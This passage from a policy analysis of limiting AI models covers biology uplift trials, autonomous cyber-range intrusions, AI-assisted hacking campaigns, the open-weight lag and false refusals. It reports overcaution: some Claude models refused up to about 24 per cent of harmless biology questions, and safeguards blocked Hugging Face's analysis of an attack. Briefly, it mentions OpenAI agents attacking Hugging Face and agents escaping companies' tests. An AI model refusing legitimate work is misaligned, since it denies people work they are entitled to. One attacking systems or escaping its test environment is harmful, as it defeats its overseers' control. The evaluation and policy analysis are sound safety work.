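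In the second trial, the biologists planned for a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same summary, reports that expert graders found no plan that was both credible and owed a great deal to the model. The model tended to over-complicate experiments and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. Anthropic also had specialists probe the model directly. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third part of the summary, reports that they gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning a "force multiplier", and that nobody gave the top rating. They did find its answers specific enough to save experts time.

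These are the only published trials with people that clearly used a 2026 model, and later models have probably become more helpful. Anthropic was already less sure that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher of its two biological thresholds, and outside reviewers want better evidence for such judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to run more tests with people, develop new ones with third parties and commission independent assessments of the risk. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic introduced its most recent automated test for the higher threshold in May, which matters because tests that have become too easy for a model can make it look safer than it is.

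### A trial that could settle more of the dispute

People who see models as ordinary tools can fairly cite the laboratory trial as evidence that physical obstacles still stop most would-be attackers, even those with a frontier model without filters. Brooks said in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. This fits the trial's main result, although a true gain of 1.4 times would not be negligible. The Mythos Preview trial also supports their view, because it produced no complete protocol.

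Supporters of limits have better evidence on knowledge and planning. Novices with models outscored experts on difficult virology questions, and people with models got further at almost every step in the laboratory. The case for limits is strongest for trained people, who have the manual skill that the novices needed but lacked, and the judgement to use a model well. This case also has the least direct evidence, because the novice trials excluded trained people and the expert trials included no laboratory work.

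A more decisive trial would use 2026 models and recruit people with some training, such as recent biology graduates. Each would attempt a complete but harmless project, from choosing a method to producing a result, and the researchers would divide them at random into four groups:

- The first would have only the internet.
- The second would also have the best open-weight model.
- The third would have the best closed model without safeguards.
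- The fourth would have the same closed model with its public safeguards.

Comparing the third group with the first would measure the closed model's uplift, comparing it with the second would indicate the model's marginal risk, and comparing it with the fourth would show what the safeguards achieve. If the third group did no better than the second, it would be hard to justify limits on the closed model on biological grounds. If it did much better and the safeguards removed most of the advantage, it would be hard to maintain that models are ordinary tools for this capability.

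Trained participants would also make the trial more informative statistically. By a standard formula, researchers would need roughly 250 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. If participants were skilled enough that half succeeded with only the internet, about 75 in each group would give the same chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent. Detecting smaller effects would take more people in either case.

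A shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to running laboratory trials than cost. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, less than the $2.9 million he gives for developing LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. But the trial took four people more than a year, and Righetti expects trials with experts to be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and work closer to real weapons needs more oversight.

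Trials are also slow. Developers released four frontier models while the novices were still in the laboratory. Righetti therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. That reasoning doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it after release.

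Even for closed models, Righetti thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop and early use helps reduce false refusals. A developer unsure of the danger could do part of this work with little effect on its users by running a new filter on real requests and checking its decisions before letting it block any.

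## How much AI models help hackers and defenders

The novices in the biology trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand, but a model connected to the right software can carry out the steps of a cyberattack itself, leaving the attacker with much less to do.

A program that tries to break into a computer also usually works or fails quickly, whereas someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a method has failed. A model that is usually wrong can therefore still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

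Attackers and defenders can both use a model to search for software flaws, so the number of flaws it can find does not show which side gains more. That depends on who searches first and how soon users get the fix.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each challenge tests only one of the many skills a real attack combines, AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish.

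One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across them. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If they were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five.

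The December results are much less likely to be luck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the research section of a fictional company's network. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

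| Range | Model | Reported | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
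| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

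AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates for the newest models are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and those models complete nearly all of them. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

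A separate evaluation by the security lab Irregular found similar progress, but also some limits. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against any fully hardened ones. On short tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, its average success rate was 100 per cent, up from 85 per cent for Sol. On tasks about avoiding detection, it scored 52 per cent, barely above Sol's 51.

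### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy partly answers that question. Its computers had automatic protection, but nobody monitored or responded to the alerts. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows more about what a model can do inside a network than about how it would get in.

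Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that help attackers. Help Net Security notes that the simulated company was small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. Forgotten servers and staff who click on bad links would probably have made the attack easier. But Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on for logins and security, so the result may not apply to those companies.

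Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports the NCSC's view that the newest models could possibly, perhaps probably, break into some British companies' networks, and that defenders could detect such attacks if they responded in time.

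Defenders might not respond to an alarm. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which the American cyber security agency CISA broke into the networks of a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them from going further. The government organisation received security alerts but did not act on them, so an automatic alarm would have been of little use to it against an AI attacker.

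### How attackers have used the models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, calls it the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Later campaigns relied less on closed models such as Claude.

The largest AI-assisted hacking campaign that researchers have described in detail began on 17 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a hacking group with links to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. The group used ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion, and ran it mainly on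 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It estimated that there were about 140 break-ins, but had only moderate confidence in the evidence for some of them. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, which is another reason to rely more on the confirmed figure. Even nine intrusions would be a lot for one operation in 11 days.

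People still ran the operation. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a person picked the targets and stepped in at decision points, while the model chose and sent the individual commands. The techniques were familiar. For example, the hackers got into one Greek government body using keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never replaced those keys.

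The model mainly added speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, so the attackers were not necessarily 37 times as productive. But an operator who doesn't have to type each command can supervise several intrusions at once, as CrowdStrike saw Vapor Panda do.

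In another campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing an AI agent. Three to four days later they controlled the network's main administrator accounts. Kaspersky, the security company that investigated, found that copying passwords and exporting a database had taken less than an hour. A security team that checks its alerts once a day could have missed that stage.

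AI tools also seem to help people without a state behind them. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike attributed ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions to someone who was probably acting alone. Google's security researchers have seen extortion gangs use the program since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. A Google researcher, Rohit Nambiar, said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involvement. (He was talking about criminals and spies, not about the agents that escaped from companies' own tests.)

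### Whether attacks have increased

Attacks that use AI have increased sharply by every available count. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that activity by attackers using AI rose 89 per cent during 2025. The company saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One such attack recently hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and separate ones hit the Canadian government and the European Commission.

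These figures are weaker evidence that attacks in general have become more common. If a gang that carried out ten attacks a month by hand starts using AI for all ten, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises by ten but the total stays the same. Investigators may also be finding more AI-assisted attacks because they have learned to recognise tools like ARTEX.

ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's overall totals for the year to August 2026. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them, and classed 80 of those 337 as nationally significant. One year's totals cannot show a trend, and these end before the October campaigns and the November surge. They also don't measure how much money or data victims lost.

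The same report suggests that attackers have not needed new methods. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with phishing, a flaw in internet-facing software, the misuse of a genuine account, or a weakness in remote access. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

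### What defenders have gained

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the clearest figures on defence. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla's engineers used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which they fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws for Firefox 148. The engineers may have searched harder or in different places the second time, so Mythos Preview is not necessarily twelve times as good at finding flaws.

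Attackers would probably not have found some of the 271 flaws for years, so the number of attacks Mozilla prevented is unknown and may be far smaller. Fixing the flaws is still a more tangible result than a test score, because attackers can no longer use any of them against people who have installed the update.

The internet company Cloudflare tried Mythos Preview on code in critical parts of its systems. The model could combine several minor flaws into a more serious one and write a program to check whether an attack would work. That check helps a security team with hundreds of possible flaws decide which to fix first, because a working attack shows that a flaw can be exploited.

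Defenders can also use models to check their own systems for setup mistakes. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using models to look for such mistakes in the institute's own research platform. For organisations that write no software, these checks may be more useful than finding new flaws, because many intrusions begin with an exposed system or a badly protected account.

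### Saxe's argument against restriction

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks that limits on these capabilities leave everyone less safe. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers and defenders can use the same models, so the outcome depends on who adopts them, how, and how quickly. In his view, limits mostly hold back defenders, who would do well with the best tools, because attackers will get good tools whatever the rules are. Some of his premises have held up better than others since he published the argument on 1 July.

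Saxe first notes that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before release. Mozilla's results support this. But defenders do not work as one team. A thousand engineers at a browser company cannot fix a water company's old control system, and an attacker who fails at one organisation can move on to the next.

He also expects defenders to gain more from AI because they are already losing. He writes that a skilled and well-funded team can get into any organisation it likes with traditional methods, as anyone who has paid for a penetration test knows. If so, AI adds little to what such a team can do to a single target, but it can greatly increase the number of targets the team can handle, as Vapor Panda's campaign suggests. Saxe thinks that losing gives defenders a strong motive to adopt AI. But a strong motive to improve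 security, such as by using better passwords, has not always been enough, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* still warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed.

Saxe adds that attackers already have powerful AI. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and an attacker can remove their refusals and train them further for hacking. AISI largely confirmed this in July, when it found that a leading open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But a few months can matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The NCSC expects that open-weight models could match Astra during 2027, so defenders may have some months to prepare for attackers that skilled.

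According to Saxe, attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies' security teams would spot and block them. Vapor Panda's preference for DeepSeek fits this. But some attackers evidently find closed models worth the risk. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 used Claude, and CrowdStrike found that ARTEX also ran on a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. The security firm Deepwatch describes an intrusion campaign against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which suspected Chinese state hackers used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. Saxe's premise also slightly supports the case for restrictions, because if monitoring keeps attackers away from closed models, then monitoring is a restriction that works.

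Saxe doubts that anyone can stop these capabilities from spreading, because that would require the United States and China to cooperate. China has since taken some steps for its own reasons. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models after the Chinese government proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba also kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. These steps don't affect models that people have already downloaded, so Saxe is probably right that the capabilities will keep spreading. But governments and companies may be able to slow the spread without a treaty.

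His claim that "the sky is not falling" has held up least well. In July he could point out that attackers had had AI tools for writing deceptive messages for years without transforming their operations, and that AI mostly improved existing tactics. The second point still holds, but the increase in the autumn shows that old tactics can do much more damage when a model carries them out against hundreds of organisations.

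Saxe draws two conclusions, and the evidence supports one much better than the other. He wants developers to make closed models with strong cyber skills widely available, and to monitor their use, detect abuse and respond quickly. This is less radical than his title suggests, because a developer that watches its users and closes accounts is still limiting what they can do. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, although he concedes that attackers could use these without being observed.

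He makes the second proposal because he fears that if American companies abandon this market, most AI in democratic countries could end up running on models under China's indirect control, some of which would be carrying out commands on important servers. He thinks this danger far outweighs the help to attackers. The concern is serious, but he supports it by describing an imagined future, without estimating either risk. Also, a hospital that needs an open-weight model for its records could use one that is unable to break into networks.

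### How fast defenders can repair their systems

Matthew Ferren, a former US Defense Department official, also wants wide access for defenders. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he describes a "window of opportunity" in which American organisations can fix as many flaws as possible before their adversaries have similar models. He would accept some malicious users gaining access. Wide access conflicts to some extent with keeping that window open, since each expansion makes attackers more likely to get the capability. His case is therefore strongest for giving the models quickly to those who can fix the most flaws.

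Once a software flaw is found, someone has to write, test and release a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI can greatly speed up the first stages, but it helps less with installation when, for example, a hospital has to schedule a shutdown before it can update a scanner.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same program and that each day a tenth of those still unprotected install the fix. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, 229 hospitals are still exposed when they finish. If a model helps them finish in one day, 900 are still exposed. For that number to be 229, 77 per cent of the hospitals would have to install the fix on the first day.

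Some attackers already work at about this speed. Citing CrowdStrike's research, SiliconANGLE reports that in one case two hacking groups began attacking within 24 hours, and that CrowdStrike was investigating leads at more than 80 victims within four days. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that CrowdStrike also thinks AI models are probably adding to the number of publicly disclosed flaws. Although each discovery is a success for whoever made it, it also gives overworked technicians another update to install.

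The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, update or monitor. A bank can probably do much of this. It is harder for an energy company whose control systems were built before anyone thought of connecting them to the internet, and which may have no spare system to use while the old one is offline.

Saxe himself says that defenders should use AI to fix the neglected problems that let attackers into most networks, such as out-of-date software, accounts with too many privileges and logins that need only a password. This is good advice, but organisations can do most of that work without a frontier model. A school with one overworked technician needs time and money more than it needs Mythos, so limiting public access to the most capable models does it little harm unless the limit also applies to its software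 suppliers.

Restrictions on AI models weaken defence most when they apply to software makers, security firms and the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source programs. The volunteers are the easiest to overlook, since they may have no employer to apply for access on their behalf and no budget to pay for it. Ferren proposes that the US government fund defenders' access where AI companies will not, and help test open-source projects and industrial control systems that now get too little attention. Such a programme would find many more flaws, so its budget would also have to cover fixing them.

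## What limits achieve and cost when similar models can be downloaded

A limit on a closed model keeps a capability from attackers only until they can download a model that is about as good. The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's level of capability. If the lag is four months, even a perfect limit gives defenders a head start of only about four months.

### How large the lag is

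Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight one and count the time between the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this in May 2026 with an index that combines many tests. It found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap in ability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

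The figure of four to seven months for cyber security comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The strongest open-weight model in its tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of a closed model four months older, but that its overall ability was similar to that of a model six months older.

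Two sources give newer figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the overall lag on 3 December for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo.

| Measured by | Date | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
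| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Some of these differences come from when the lag was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. The October figure for cyber security may include similar growth. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months before, and GLM-5.3 had been out for well over a month by then. The table therefore doesn't show that the cyber lag grew between July and October.

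Published tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, compares results on public tests and private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concludes that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, though its data are imperfect. But the outside companies that host open models for such tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so a developer's real lead may be longer.

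One recent comparison suggests a narrower gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the testing company Vals tested models on breaking into simulated company networks. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only through its restricted programme completed about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent. On the harder of the two networks, GPT-6 Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. OpenAI has stronger cyber models than GPT-6 Sol, so some lag remains. But an attacker can now download a model that comes fairly close to one that OpenAI offers only to users who pass a check.

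### What a few months are worth

If defenders with early access to a closed model fixed 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, 80 per cent would remain after one month, 64 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 21 per cent after seven. At that rate, attackers could still find about half as many flaws at the high end of AISI's range as at the low end.

The gain is much smaller if defenders can never fix some of the flaws. If half are in old equipment that nobody can update, and defenders fix the other half at the same rate, 70 per cent of all the flaws remain after four months and 60 per cent after seven.

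There is some evidence that defenders used their head start. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The firms disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 per cent more than expected from a comparison with 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer because large firms resemble each other more, but its result is still uncertain because Anthropic chose the 13 firms.

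A fix also has to reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer could spend months finding flaws before attackers have a comparable model and still expose its users by publishing fixes too long before delivering them.

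In biology, nobody can send out an update that protects people from a pathogen, but delay still has some value because it postpones harm. In the earlier hypothetical example, a model's help led to 800 extra deaths a year, so keeping that help from every attacker for four months would avoid about 267 deaths even if society made no preparations. Society could also use the time to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders, but four months is short for that work. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so the lag in biology may be quite different.

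If developers limit each new model, attackers without access stay several months behind for as long as downloadable models lag the newest ones. Defenders then keep an advantage, although the models available to attackers still improve every year.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts that the delay mattered as much as many people predicted. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month since its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he still largely holds his view but is nervous about it, and that "fine" may not have been the right word.

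The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence than Lambert suggests. Large software companies had been using Mythos to fix their products since April. If it had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before those fixes existed. The surge in discoveries in October does not prove him wrong either, because defenders search for flaws too and could have been working harder. Lambert expected a leak to speed up attacks without creating a wholly new level of danger, and that is still plausible.

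### Whether the lag will last

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so decisions in China strongly affect the lag. The export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 would cover tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the use of language models abroad if officials consider them "world-leading".

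Developers responded to the draft in different ways. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, even though Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open-weight models. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but still published the weights. In August, before the draft appeared, Z.ai had already carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems ahead of publishing GLM-5.3.

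The ban probably had other motives besides concern about misuse. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees such capabilities as strategic assets. If so, the ban could deny them to foreign criminals while leaving Chinese state hackers with full access.

The overall lag is now a worse guide to the cyber lag than it was in the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only two months behind in general ability when it came out, but its developer had deliberately weakened one of its skills. People who decide how long to limit a cyber model should therefore look at cyber tests.

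If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow from three months to about six by Raschka's measure, because the best American open-weight model is further behind than the best Chinese one. In the earlier example, defenders would have left 26 per cent of the flaws unfixed after six months, compared with 51 per cent after three. That is a real improvement, but attackers would still catch up within a year.

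Other developments could shorten the lag. AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would quickly match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If Lambert is right, the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in less than five months. Ding and Anderson also do not name DeepSeek, whose model the Vapor Panda hackers used, among the companies that have cut back. The Chinese rule was still a draft when they wrote, and a developer that lost customers to a less cautious rival might change its mind.

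A lag of three to seven months is a reasonable assumption for planning, but a developer or government that relies on it should measure it again after each major release. If an open-weight model has already caught up, the limit still burdens honest users but protects hardly anyone.

### What can still control published weights

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody could switch off GLM-5.3 this way, because its weights can be downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at certain chokepoints. The most obvious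 is just before publication, when China's draft rule would apply.

| Control | Effect on a copy that someone has already downloaded |
|---|---|
| Ban on publishing the weights | None |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Lasts until someone trains the model on such material |
| Trained refusals | Stay in the copy, but its owner can remove them |
| Filters, monitoring and closed accounts | None, unless the user rents the model from a host that applies them |
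| Removal from download sites | None, though new copies become harder to find |
| Laws against harmful use | Apply as before, if the police can find the user |

Regulating hosting companies can limit access to the largest open-weight models, because running them takes far more computing power than most people own. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 study which found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. A rule for hosts would therefore mainly delay the spread of a given capability, and organised groups with their own servers could ignore it.

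Leaving material out of training is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because someone has to find the missing material and pay for more training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material out balances cost and effectiveness well but is imperfect.

Users can sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models too, but in biology they may not need to. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of them. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 per cent. A user whose question Claude refuses can therefore usually get an answer from DeepSeek.

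The test counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one, so it does not show that DeepSeek's answers would help an attacker as much as Claude's. A limit on the closed model protects people to the extent that its answers would have been better than DeepSeek's. That difference could be large in biology, where a beginner may not notice a mistake.

A closed service also lets its developer see misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic would not have seen this activity if the users had run an open-weight model on their own computers. Because banned users may switch to such a model, developers have a reason to look carefully at suspicious accounts before closing them.

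### Legitimate requests that models refuse

Marshall and colleagues also measured false refusals, using 144 harmless biology questions. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 about 21 per cent, and several other Claude models between 11 and 14 per cent.

Marshall and colleagues deliberately included many questions on borderline subjects such as virology, laboratory safety and general facts about biological weapons, and most of the false refusals concerned these subjects. The figures therefore do not mean that Claude refused a fifth of all ordinary biology questions. A teacher preparing a class on the history of biological weapons might have met false refusals often, but a student of plant genetics would rarely have noticed them.

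The strictest models also refused more of the dangerous questions, so some of the burden may be necessary for safety. But a model can refuse most dangerous questions without refusing many harmless ones. In May, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 80 per cent of the questions it should have refused and less than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Between May and July, the share of dangerous questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose by 28 percentage points to 73.5 per cent, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. Both models still let through many more dangerous questions than Claude did, and the last few may be the hardest to stop without blocking harmless ones.

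Comparable public figures for cyber security are lacking, and OpenAI's test of its Daybreak tiers did not measure false refusals.

The best-known account of a false refusal in cyber security comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to analyze the attack. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempt to exploit a system and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. One of them was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

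Graded access would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had it before the attack. Even two days, the target for Anthropic's lowest tier, is a long time for a company under attack. Developers could reduce this problem by letting organisations register before an emergency, or by keeping staff on call who can lift a block within an hour.

False refusals do less harm when the user can switch to a good open-weight model, as Hugging Face could. But honest users may find it harder to switch than attackers do. A criminal can just download a new model, while a government laboratory may have a rule against Chinese software, and a hospital needs time to check a model before using it with patients' data.

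### What open weights offer

Privacy is one of the clearest benefits of open-weight models for users such as India's CERT-In, which hesitated to send sensitive government data to Anthropic's servers. An organisation can also train one further for a special task, such as reading its old maintenance records.

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, which is valuable in research. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July, a few weeks after their first tests, the rates at which three of them refused dangerous questions had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. A scientist could not have reproduced the first results by then. With a saved copy of an open-weight model, another researcher can repeat the test on the same version years later.

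Outsiders can also use the weights to study how a model works inside, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this. But most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code secret, so researchers can't check what these models learned from.

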